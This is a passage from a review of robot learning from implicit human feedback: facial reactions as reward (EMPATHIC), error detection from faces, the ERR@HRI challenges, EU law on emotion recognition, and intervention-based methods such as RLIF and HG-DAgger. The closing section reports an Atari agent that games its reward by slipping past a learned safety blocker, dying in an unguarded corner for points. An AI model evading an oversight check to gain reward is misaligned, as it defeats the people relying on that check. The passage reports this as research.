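The method has two stages. In the first, people watch an agent whose rewards the researchers already know, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards from the observers' faces. Cui and colleagues call the trained network a reaction mapping. In the second stage, someone watches an agent do a task without a predefined reward function. The mapping converts that person's reactions into estimated rewards, and the agent learns from those. The network's only input is the face, with no information about what the agent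 is doing. This probably makes it less accurate, but it also lets a mapping learned from a driving game score a robot arm's movements.

### Paying people to care about a taxi

In the first-stage task, a simulated taxi, drawn as a yellow bus, drove around an eight-by-eight grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Every other move scored zero. The taxi was designed to drive badly. After each pick-up or collision, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and at every step there was a 10% chance it would choose again. Cui and colleagues hoped the sudden changes of course would provoke more reactions. If the taxi always reached the object it was heading for, its gains and losses would cancel out on average, since 6 − 1 − 5 = 0.

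Seventeen people each watched three episodes. They started with $12 in poker chips, exactly enough to lease a taxi three times at $4 each. They gained $6 for every passenger and lost $1 or $5 for every collision, then exchanged their chips for a gift card at the end. They also picked which vehicle to lease, though the choice changed only its appearance, and drove the taxi themselves in a practice session. Nobody told them that a machine would learn from their reactions.

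The payment serves as the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. It gave the researchers good reason to think that the observers wanted a high score. Nobody pays the observer in the second stage, so the method assumes that a frown means much the same thing whether the loss is a broken cup or five dollars.

### Which moment a face belongs to

Cui and colleagues processed the videos with OpenFace, a program that estimates head position and the strength of individual facial movements, such as raising the outer eyebrow. They also measured how quickly the head moved back and forth, which helps identify nods and shakes. Two of the researchers separately marked seven gestures in the videos by hand, without seeing the game: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls.

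The reactions tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it, which makes their timing far less predictable than that of an ErrP. For a robot that acts every 1.5 seconds, this 6.4-second range covers about four actions. Frowns were associated with bad events and nods with good ones, and both typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event.

EMPATHIC deals with this by giving the network a window of video around each event. The window runs from k frames before the event to ℓ frames after it, where each "frame" combines several consecutive video images. A random search over window lengths and other settings found the best results with k = 0 and ℓ = 12, so the window began at the event and looked only forward. The estimate for each event therefore arrived late, and the network ignored anything the observer's face did in anticipation. (This doesn't show that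 anticipation is uninformative, since the search tried only some of the possible settings on a small dataset.)

Smiles made up a large share of the hand-marked gestures but were not strongly associated with either good or bad events, which undermines the practice in several earlier systems of counting every smile as approval. Reactions to roadblocks and parked cars also looked much alike, although the penalty for one was five times the penalty for the other. Individual gestures seem to be a more reliable sign of whether an event was good or bad than of how bad it was.

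Cui and colleagues also tried to predict several other quantities from the same faces, including the long-run value of each action, whether it was the best one available and a measure of surprise. Each time, the networks memorised the training videos and did no better on new ones than a constant guess. The team suspects timing was the problem, because two neighbouring steps have almost identical windows of video but may have quite different values. Uneventful driving usually separates pick-ups and collisions, so their windows are easier to tell apart.

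The mapping learned to recognise reactions to a crash, but not to the wrong turn that led to it, so the agent still has to work out which of its earlier moves were mistakes. An ErrP that follows a single bad move is more useful for identifying those mistakes.

### From a grimace to a reward function

For each event, the network outputs three probabilities, one for each possible reward. The taxi program knows which kind of object it has just hit but not what that object is worth. There are six ways of assigning +6, −1 and −5 to the three kinds of object, and the program keeps a probability for each of these rankings. After every reaction it updates them with Bayes' rule:

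P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

where m is a ranking, x is the observer's reaction and q is the reward event. In practice, the program multiplies the old probability of each ranking by the probability the network gives to the reward which that ranking assigns to the object. It then rescales the six results so that they add up to 1.

The numbers in this example are invented. The taxi starts by treating all possible assignments of rewards to events as equally likely, then hits a parked car. The observer winces, and the network assigns a probability of 0.2 to a reward of +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.5 to −5. The taxi then picks up a passenger, the observer nods, and the network assigns 0.60 to +6, 0.25 to −1 and 0.15 to −5.

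| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the car | After the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

In the top row, the nod changes 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. Dividing by 0.365, the total of all six products, gives 0.41. After two fairly ambiguous reactions, the two rankings that put the passenger first have a combined probability of 0.66. The taxi then follows a policy that is close to optimal for the most probable ranking, so it looks for passengers.

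Weak evidence can accumulate quickly in this way, but only if the reactions are independent. An observer who is irritable for a whole minute may frown at everything, and the program will count every frown as new evidence. The result also depends on the initial probabilities. In a test on recorded reactions, Cui and colleagues tried six sets of them, and the program recovered the true ranking from four. The hardest set assigned 90% to a ranking with the roadblock and the parked car swapped, which makes sense if people react to both in much the same way.

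### How well the faces predicted reward

Before training the network, the six researchers tried the task themselves. Each watched one shortened episode from each of the 17 observers, with coloured blocks hiding the objects, and ranked the three objects by how valuable they seemed. The score was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for a complete reversal.

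The six people averaged 0.209, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.569, or 78% of pairs, and the worst scored below zero. Only the best did significantly better than guessing after the researchers corrected for running six tests. People have a lifetime of practice at reading faces, and these six knew exactly how the experiment worked, so the weak average suggests that many of the faces did not reveal much, although the best score is evidence that they revealed something.

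The network also ranked the objects better than chance when tested on one held-out episode per observer (p = 0.0024). When Cui and colleagues trained it without the extra task of predicting hand-marked gestures, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.0207). In both cases, the network had already trained on other episodes from the same 17 people.

The live test used ten new people, who each watched one episode while the taxi learned from their reactions. The taxi scored better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended by assigning the highest probability to reward rankings that lead to optimal behaviour. If those are the two rankings that put the passenger first, guessing would succeed a third of the time and would produce seven or more successes in about 2% of such experiments. The final probability that the passenger ranked first was close to 1 in only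 three sessions.

Pure luck is an unlikely explanation for the results, but ten people are too few to show how well the method works. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, and seven out of ten with a rate from about 35% to 93%. Because of the pandemic, Cui and colleagues also had to recruit friends and run the sessions in people's homes, without payment or a practice drive. They suspect that this made the results worse, but it might also have improved them, since friends may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

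For the transfer test, 14 of the original observers watched a real robot arm sort objects on a table. The arm earned 2 points for putting an aluminium can in the recycling bin and lost 1 for anything else. It received a new command every 25 milliseconds, and nobody reacts to movements that short. Cui and colleagues therefore took the network's estimates of how positive each observer's face looked and averaged them over the whole run. They then averaged across observers and ranked the eight different runs by the result. The ranking agreed well with the true scores (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

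This is the most interesting result in the study, because the network had never trained on reactions to a robot arm. It is also fragile, since with only eight runs, a different order for one or two of them could have made it non-significant. The 0.70 is based on a group average, so it is more relevant to a robot watched by a group than to one with a single owner. Averaging over a run avoids the delay problem but loses the feedback on individual movements, so the robot would still have to work out which part of the run people disliked.

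The observers in the first stage were all aged 18 to 28, and most were computer science students. Cui and colleagues warn that a mapping may work less well for people unlike those in its training data, and they suggest training it further on individual users. They also point out that their observers had nothing to do except watch. At home, someone might scowl at something unrelated to the robot, such as a phone, while the robot is doing well.

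### When people know that the camera counts

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, took the more usual approach of asking people to teach with their faces. In their much larger experiment, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, used TAMER to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario, pressing keys to mark good and bad moves. The researchers told some of them that happy and sad expressions would also train the agent, but it learned only from the key presses. The cameras collected data for later use.

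After exclusions, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to tell from a trainer's face whether they had just pressed the good key or the bad one. The network was right 66% of the time for trainers who did not know that their expressions mattered and 70% for those who did. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy rose more, to 73%, when the screen also showed the scores of family and friends training their own agents in the same room, and it reached 78% for competing trainers who had also been told to use their faces. Measurements of facial movement confirmed that both groups had become more expressive.

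The 66% is probably the best figure here for natural reactions, and it comes from people who were not in the network's training data. But the network was given only the two seconds around each key press, so the trainer had already marked the relevant moment. Without key presses, a robot would have to find that moment in continuous video. The EEG decoder in the wine-glass study became less accurate when it had to find the moment in a continuous signal.

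Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded training sessions, replacing each key press with the network's guess. In three of the four groups, the agent learned little more than it did from random feedback. In the group with both competition and instructions, it reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 from perfectly accurate good-or-bad labels. Both scores are poor in a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level. The replay at least matched each face to the behaviour the person was watching, and it is unclear whether Kim's simulated arm experiments did the same. The replay could not show how people would have reacted to an agent that was learning from their faces.

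If people can exaggerate their reactions to help an agent, they can also do it to get their own way. Cui and colleagues raise this possibility for a hospital robot that learns to move through busy corridors. A visitor who discovers that the robot avoids whatever people scowl at could scowl whenever it comes near, until it learns to take a longer route and delivers everyone's medicine late.

EMPATHIC is poorly protected against misleading reactions because its mapping uses only the face, so it cannot check whether a scowl makes sense given what the robot did. An observer who grimaced when the taxi picked up passengers and smiled when it hit parked cars would teach it to crash. Li and colleagues' results suggest that posed expressions might be easier for a network to read than sincere ones, although their trainers' exaggerated expressions matched their real judgments. Neither team tested people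 who were trying to mislead the agent. Giving the mapping information about the task might expose some implausible reactions, but it would make the mapping harder to use on a new task.

### What later studies found

Later experiments support the claim that untaught reactions contain information about what people want, but the gains are modest. For *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded 194 people over their webcams as they played Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. The partner came over to help early in one game and late in the other. The researchers neither asked the players to be expressive nor paid them according to the score. They then tried to predict whether each player would say they preferred the early helper, the late helper or neither.

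The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1, and simple guessing strategies scored between 0.25 and 0.33. With survey answers alone, one standard classifier scored 0.50. Adding facial and head movements raised this to 0.56, and adding information about the game raised it to 0.60. Adding the nonverbal data improved two other classifiers by 0.03 but lowered a fourth's score by the same amount.

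Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers chose which scores to report. Candon and colleagues tried about 20 ways of encoding the nonverbal data on the same 194 people and reported the best result for each classifier. The best of many results tends to look good even when the added data are useless. On the other hand, the survey had already asked players whether they liked the partner's behaviour, so their faces could add little information. The researchers did not use the predictions to train an agent.

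Context also mattered in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023), which tried to replace surveys with predictions from people's nonverbal behaviour. Facial expressions alone were informative, but information about the positions of the person and the robot was more important. Both human judges and trained models were much better at telling whether an impression was good or bad than at predicting the exact rating. The taxi observers' faces had the same limitation, because they reacted similarly to small and large losses.

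A more serious problem for EMPATHIC is that reactions fade. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) published recordings of 72 people playing Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot and 40 people being photographed by a robot. They added up the strength of all facial movements as a rough measure of expressiveness. The Space Invaders players reacted more strongly the first time the robot came over to help than on its sixth visit, in the next game. They reacted even less in the last two games, but those visits are not quite comparable because by then the robot came over only after finishing its own side.

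The photographer's subjects also became slightly less expressive over 24 robot actions, although their expressiveness tended to rise within each series of four actions before a photograph, perhaps because they were preparing to pose. Still, a fixed mapping from faces to rewards would treat a muted reaction late in a session as evidence that the event mattered less. Cui and colleagues' observers watched only three episodes each, so the study could not have revealed much of this decline. Candon and colleagues recommend models that account for the history of the interaction.

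One way to compensate for weak facial signals is to combine them with an occasional direct question. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, did this for a chatbot, using 1,656 recorded video conversations between people. After each conversation, which lasted 31 minutes on average, the participants rated how positive they had felt. Because a single rating does not show which remarks made the conversation go well, Lee and colleagues trained a model to score each remark. The scores for a conversation should add up to its overall rating, and a remark should score higher if the listener's face looked positive afterwards. They then used the scores as the reward for training the language model Llama 2.

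Training on faces alone made the chatbot worse than the original model on five of eight qualities rated by crowd workers, and on all eight in a second test on different conversations. Combining faces with the overall rating improved all eight qualities in the first test and seven in the second. Chatbots trained on the rating alone did badly in both tests. This suggests that the faces helped to assign credit but were a poor guide to the goal, which would fit the finding that taxi observers smiled at good and bad events alike. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, and the listeners were reacting to other people, who may get more polite smiles than a chatbot would.

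The latest work from this research community uses a different implicit signal, the person's next action. This is easier to interpret than a smile, and its timing is known exactly. Qiping Zhang, a joint first author of the EMPATHIC study, also co-wrote *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a person and a robot make pizzas together. The robot learns from button presses and from what the person chooses to do next. The method relies on people usually picking the action that best suits their preferences, and on the same preferences applying to the robot's share of the work. In simulation, using both signals gave better estimates of people's preferences, and tests with real users showed a similar trend.

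## Detecting robot mistakes from people's faces and behaviour

A detector that relies on faces works only if people's faces show that something has gone wrong, and studies seldom check whether they do. Researchers usually script a robot's mistakes and assume that people noticed them, or have outside observers label the videos. If someone notices a mistake but keeps a straight face, the observers record no mistake. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, avoided both problems by asking the participants themselves after every exchange.

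### Noticing a mistake without showing it

Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a projected human-like face. The robot explained the recipe and asked questions to keep the person involved. Its script also made it interrupt, say too much, say too little or make irrelevant remarks. The person answered each thing the robot said, then pressed a button to show whether it had seemed like a mistake. The 240 conversations produced 2,600 exchanges, and people marked 27.2% of them as mistaken.

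People sit still for most of a conversation, so the detector first picked out the three moments when the person's face moved most. A neural network then used those moments to predict whether the robot had just made a mistake. Janssens and colleagues tried general image-recognition networks and a model that reduces a face to 52 numbers describing its expression. No version did better than guessing, and the highest AUC was 0.48.

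The test set held only a tenth of the exchanges. These probably came from about four people, since the team never split one person's data between training and testing. An AUC measured on 260 exchanges has a standard error of about 0.04. The team could therefore have missed a weak signal, but they would have found a strong one unless those four people were unusually hard to read.

To check that the method could work, the team collected 139 short clips from Tenor, an online clip library, in which people looked either plainly confused or neutral. The AUC on these clips was 0.78. The reported accuracy of 69.7% is no better than that of a program that always answered "confused", because 70% of the clips showed confusion. This test was also easier because no clip lasted more than four seconds, so the program did not have to find the right moment. When the team tested its moment-finder on 20 of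 the recipe videos, it found only 30 of the 49 moments that they had marked by hand. Some of the failure may therefore be due to the software.

Human raters provide better evidence that the expressions themselves were missing. Seventeen people unfamiliar with the study watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and said whether the robot had made a mistake. They were right 56% of the time on average, and the best rater reached 70%. Six of the 20 exchanges contained a mistake, so answering "no mistake" every time would also have scored 70%. The raters correctly judged 50% of the exchanges with a mistake and 59% of those without, a balanced accuracy of about 55%.

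The raters also disagreed about which clips looked bad. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among raters, was −0.012, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the faces had shown clear signals that the software was too crude to detect, the raters should at least have tended to pick the same clips.

The faces may still have shown something, because the raters were strangers and people may signal in ways that only somebody who knows them would recognise. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) offers some support for this. When its models were trained on one person at a time, the best detected a robot's errors with an average accuracy of 93.5% across 26 people. But somebody would have to make labelled recordings of each new user before a robot could use this approach.

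Janssens and colleagues raise several doubts about their own result. Their participants sat in a laboratory, probably expected mistakes and lost nothing when the robot made one. (EMPATHIC's taxi observers had money at stake.) The robot never responded to anyone's displeasure, so participants had little reason to show it. The button may also have weakened their facial reactions, since people who are about to report a mistake by hand have less reason to express it with their faces. This last doubt is hard to remove, because the labels would be less trustworthy without the button.

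### A robot that asks

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, had more success with a robot arm that helped people build a small bench and then pack objects into boxes. People gave the arm spoken instructions. The researchers programmed it to miss one pipe during assembly and fetch another in the wrong colour. During packing, it put a jar of nuts in with the office supplies and later stopped for seven seconds while holding a pair of earbuds.

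The system tracked the person's facial movements and classified at each instant whether they looked like a response to an error. If more than half of the last four seconds looked that way, it flagged a possible error. A language model also flagged remarks that might be reactions to an error. The system ignored any flag unless the arm was moving or had moved within the past three seconds. When it acted on a flag, it paused the arm and asked something neutral, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said no, it apologised and ran a recovery routine that the researchers had prepared. If the person said yes, it carried on and became less sensitive to faces for a while.

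Fourteen people worked with this arm and could also report errors aloud at any time. Another fourteen worked with an arm that relied only on spoken reports. In the assembly task, the first arm took 8.98 seconds on average to detect an error, and the second took 11.22. In the packing task, the averages were 4.78 and 6.74 seconds. Both arms detected every assembly error that people said they had noticed. In packing, the first arm again detected all of these errors, while the second missed about 8%.

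Faces account for only some of the detections. In the assembly task, reactions triggered 38.5% of the detections, and six in ten of those came from faces, or 23% of all errors. In the packing task, the share was 46%, although the face model had never trained on a packing task. The remaining detections came from speech, mostly from people saying outright what had gone wrong.

People also reported errors sooner to the arm that asked questions. If they had reported them as slowly as the other group did, the average delay would have been about 9.9 seconds in assembly and 6.0 in packing. By that estimate, quicker reports produced about two fifths of the gain in assembly and nearly two thirds in packing. The split is rough, since the errors that show on a face may be the ones people would have reported quickly anyway. Still, some of the benefit seems to come from a robot that invites complaints.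 One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error and had not planned to report it until the robot asked. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong.

Stiber and colleagues do not say how often the arm asked when nothing was wrong. They also did not test an arm that ignored faces and asked at regular intervals. Such an arm might have done nearly as well, so it is hard to say how much reading faces helped.

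Differences in the tasks and systems help reconcile the two studies. A missing pipe stops the work, so the person has to respond, whereas an irrelevant remark about a recipe has no such consequence and it is polite to ignore it. The system could also use the arm's movements to judge when a reaction was worth considering. Most importantly, asking the person a question turned a doubtful reading of their face into a clear answer, so the reading only had to be good enough to justify asking. A system that converts facial expressions directly into rewards has no such check, so every misread smile enters the training data.

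Janssens and colleagues likewise suggest that designers draw out feedback where they need it. A learning agent could also use each answer to label the facial expression that prompted the question. Stiber and colleagues used the answers only to adjust the system's sensitivity, but they propose retraining the face model on them as a next step.

### A coffee robot in a hallway

Outside the laboratory, people reacted to robot mistakes, but also to many other things. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. It served 49 people over 39 interactions and made 43 errors, such as brewing without a capsule and delivering a cup of hot water. People reacted visibly or audibly to all but one of the errors.

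That 98% is consistent with the recipe study because the raters had different tasks. The people coding the coffee videos knew when an error had occurred and looked for any reaction that followed, which began 19 seconds later on average. The recipe raters had to decide whether there had been an error at all, as a robot in the hallway would.

Smiles were not a reliable sign of an error. People smiled at 60% of errors, but they also smiled in 62% of interactions when nothing was going wrong. Interactions lasted over five minutes, which left plenty of time for a smile, so smiles may still be more frequent just after an error than at other moments. Leaning in and talking were also similarly common in both cases. Some rarer reactions distinguished errors much better. People grimaced at 21% of errors and froze at 14%, and coders saw neither reaction outside errors. People looked shocked at 23% of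 errors, but in only 3% of interactions when nothing was going wrong.

The most useful sign of an error was people reaching in to help the robot, which they did after 44% of the errors and never at other times. However, the robot could not recognise the help, and some people's attempts to help made things worse.

People also reacted when the robot got something right. Three of the seven people who came back had seen an error on an earlier visit and reacted when it did not happen again. One said "oh it worked this time". A detector relying on surprise alone would have marked those successes as mistakes. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, found something similar with 41 people and a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley for emergency supplies. Participants associated failures with confusion, annoyance and frustration, and successes with surprise and relief. As failures repeated,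 confusion fell and frustration rose, so a detector that had learned to look for confusion would get worse at finding failures as they repeated.

Being with other people changes the signal even more. Groups at the coffee robot spoke about 69 sentences per interaction, compared with three for people on their own. For 96% of the errors they saw, groups said something informative beyond the fact that an error had happened, while people alone did so for 15%. But groups also talked far more about things unrelated to the robot, at 4.2 sentences a minute compared with 0.1. For groups, a microphone would be more useful than a camera if the software could tell which remarks were about the robot.

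A few of the reactions were to behaviour that the designers had intended. The arm gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, and some people took this for an error. Such reactions are false alarms if the detector is meant to find faults, but they may be valid complaints if it is meant to learn what people like to see a robot do.

### Three rounds of a shared test

Since 2024, researchers in human-robot interaction have run a yearly competition called ERR@HRI. Teams build detectors from shared recordings, and the organisers test the detectors on recordings of other people. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which used 700 minutes of conversations between 23 employees and a robot well-being coach at their workplace. Teams had to detect the robot's mistakes, moments when the employee seemed awkward, and moments when either occurred.

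The organisers ranked entries on accuracy and macro F1 together. For a single class, such as "mistake", F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of "mistake" verdicts that are right and R is the share of true mistakes found. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "mistake" and "no mistake". A detector that guesses at random, but predicts mistakes as often as they occur, gets a macro F1 of 0.5 however common mistakes are. If 17% of moments are mistakes, for example, it scores 0.17 on "mistake" and 0.83 on "no mistake".

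A detector that never reports a mistake has a macro F1 of 0.45 and an accuracy of 83% under the same conditions. The third-placed entry, described in *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024* (Pramanick and Rossi, 2024), performed almost the same, with an accuracy of 82% and a macro F1 of 0.46 on robot mistakes. Because accuracy counted towards the ranking, a detector could rank higher by reporting fewer mistakes.

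In *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data*, Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster (2024) report the same problem with their own entry. Several of their best-scoring models predicted "no mistake" almost all the time. When they gave missed mistakes more weight in training, one model's F1 for mistakes alone rose from 0.09 to 0.30, but its accuracy was only 45%. Even an F1 of 0.30 is poor, because mistakes took up 16% of the training and validation recordings, and a program that always predicted a mistake would have scored 0.28.

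In *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, Wachowiak, Tisnikar and colleagues (2024) found that their winning entry relied heavily on who spoke when, rather than on faces, and that posture data worsened its performance. The robot's mistakes included interrupting people and failing to answer, which are themselves patterns of who spoke when. The model may therefore have detected many mistakes directly, with little help from people's reactions to them.

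The organisers' baselines, simple detectors that teams had to beat, show how hard each task was. Guessing would score 0.5 on both measures.

| Year | What the detector had to find | Measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mistakes by the robot coach | Macro F1 | 0.54 |
| 2024 | Awkwardness in the employee | Macro F1 | 0.57 |
| 2024 | Either of the two | Macro F1 | 0.42 |
| 2025 | Departures from the robot's intended behaviour | AUC | 0.59 |
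| 2025 | Attempts by the user to correct the robot | AUC | 0.70 |
| 2026 | Reactions to watching a failure | Macro F1 | 0.502 |
| 2026 | Expectation that things will end badly | AUC | 0.564 |

*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which used 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Coders marked 414 departures from the robot's intended behaviour but only 224 occasions when a user visibly tried to interrupt and correct it. They also noted that users did not react to every error. The AUC is higher for detecting these corrections partly because, by definition, coders marked only the ones they could see. The count therefore leaves out anyone who disliked an answer but said nothing.

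Cao and colleagues also tested their baselines as if they were running live. On the first task, the detector caught 39.5% of the errors, which works out to 34 of 86, and raised 163 false alarms. About five in six alarms were therefore false. On the second task, more than nine in ten alarms were false. An agent that treated each alarm as a penalty would mostly be penalized for correct actions.

The 2026 round, described by Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, gave teams raw webcam video for the first time. In one set of recordings, 45 people watched 40 videos of people or robots failing and six in which nothing went wrong. The baseline scored 0.502 overall, but its F1 was 0.89 for failures and 0.11 for the ordinary videos because it called nearly everything a failure. The labels came from the videos, as in most earlier work, so a viewer who missed the failure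 or did not care still counted as having reacted to one.

In the other set, 29 people watched videos that stopped just before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well. The detector had to infer their prediction from about two seconds of video of their faces. Such a prediction is closer to value than to reward. It could warn a robot before the cup fell, as long as the person's expectation was right, but an AUC of 0.564 is too low for that purpose.

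Cao and colleagues report that two teams beat the 2025 baselines, and Parreira and colleagues report that three teams each beat a 2026 baseline in at least one track. Neither paper gives the teams' scores. Because the baselines were so close to chance, a team could have beaten them and still performed poorly, or it could have performed quite well.

### Consent and the law on reading emotions

Recordings of faces are hard to share, which slows this research and probably skews it. Of the 43 employees who talked to the robot coach, only 23 agreed to let others use their data, even in processed form. If those who declined were more reserved, the detectors were trained on a livelier group than the office workers they would be used with.

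The first two competitions released only measurements taken from the recordings, such as the strength of each facial movement. Pramanick and Rossi argue that this may discard subtle changes and carry over the measuring software's mistakes, though they acknowledge that sharing raw video reduces privacy. The 2026 organisers released raw video of crowd workers to teams that signed an agreement not to share it. *REFLEX Dataset* (Khanna, Naoum and colleagues, 2025) falls between these approaches, with recordings of 55 people whose robot partner repeatedly failed to put objects on a shelf. It covers each person with a black silhouette but includes software estimates of 48 emotions based on their face.

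A robot in a public place can record people who never agreed to take part. The coffee robot's designers taped a line on the floor, put up signs and asked for consent on the ordering screen, and they left passers-by's speech out of the analysis. A robot in someone's home would also film visitors, and few hosts will mark the floor with tape.

Some uses of these detectors may also be illegal in the European Union. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so the ban affects products more than experiments.

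An error detector counts as emotion recognition under the Act if it identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about the face. The examples of emotions in the Act's preamble include surprise, embarrassment and satisfaction. The preamble excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. It also excludes merely detecting an obvious smile or frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

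A company could argue that its detector goes directly from facial movements to the conclusion that the robot made a mistake, which is a statement about the robot. This argument seems reasonable for a system like Stiber's, which asks a question and then acts on the answer. It seems much weaker for a detector of user awkwardness. The 2024 competition defined awkwardness as looking confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable, and tested detection on recordings from a workplace. A reward model that estimates how pleased someone looks would face a similar problem, since satisfaction is on the list.

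Teaching robots are a harder case. A robot tutor would benefit from noticing that a pupil is confused, but schools are one of the two places where the ban applies. Confusion is not among the preamble's examples, and Janssens and colleagues call it an "affective-cognitive state", partly emotion and partly thought, so a regulator could reasonably decide either way on whether the ban covers it.

The safety exception would probably cover a factory arm that stops when a nearby worker looks alarmed. It is less likely to cover an arm that also uses workers' faces to learn how fast they like to receive parts. The ban does not apply in private homes, but the Act still treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever deploys it to tell the people exposed to it. A robot that learns only from people taking over the controls avoids most of these questions, because it can detect a takeover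 without inferring how the person feels.

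## Interventions as a penalty: the RLIF method

A recording of a takeover contains both the decision to step in and the actions that followed. In the kitchen example, the woman's steering shows how she got the arm out of trouble in a hurry, which may not be how she would want it to clear a table.

Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF) treats a human takeover as a penalty and trains the robot to avoid it, whereas most methods that learn from takeovers copy the person's steering. Luo, Dong and colleagues (*RLIF*, 2023) designed the method for people who can tell that a robot is doing badly but may not do the task well themselves.

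### Copying the correction

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce somebody's actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, an expert does the task and the policy learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. But when the policy drives a car on its own, a slightly wrong turn can take the car to a part of the road where the expert never drove. The policy has no examples from there, so its next action is likely to be worse.

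*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly such errors can build up. A policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand, 100 steps could contain 10 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if one mistake never led to another.

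Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The current policy chooses the actions, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. The program adds these labels to the earlier ones, trains a new policy and repeats the process. The training data therefore includes the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost is then guaranteed to be at most roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. This is a large improvement if the expert can recover quickly. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u may grow with T, and the advantage then disappears.

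DAgger is awkward for human experts because they have to say how they would steer a car that they are not steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take over. The person watches the car, takes the wheel when the car gets into an unsafe situation and drives without interruption until it is safe again. Only these recovery actions go into the training data.

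Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In a similar amount of driving with each method, the policy trained by behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy did each once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. (Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little driving data to draw firm conclusions.)

HG-DAgger also makes some use of the timing of takeovers. Its policy consists of several neural networks, and the program records how much their outputs differ each time the person takes the wheel. It averages the last quarter of these readings to get a danger threshold. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold collided about 12 times as often per metre as cars that started below it. The timing of takeovers therefore gave information about risk, but HG-DAgger does not use it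 to train the policy.

Both methods assume that the person's actions are worth copying. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake hard when it is about to hit something, but it would do better to learn not to get that close.

### Earlier uses of the decision to step in

Other researchers had already used a person's decision to step in to train agents. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted agents to learn Atari games without ever causing a catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched an untrained agent play in slow motion and vetoed any action that was about to cause one. Each veto replaced the agent's action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate the vetoes and took over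 from the researcher for the rest of training.

The team chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the blocker only reduced deaths, from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

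An earlier blocker for Road Runner had failed because the agent found a way around it. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The blocker did not classify this position as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent.

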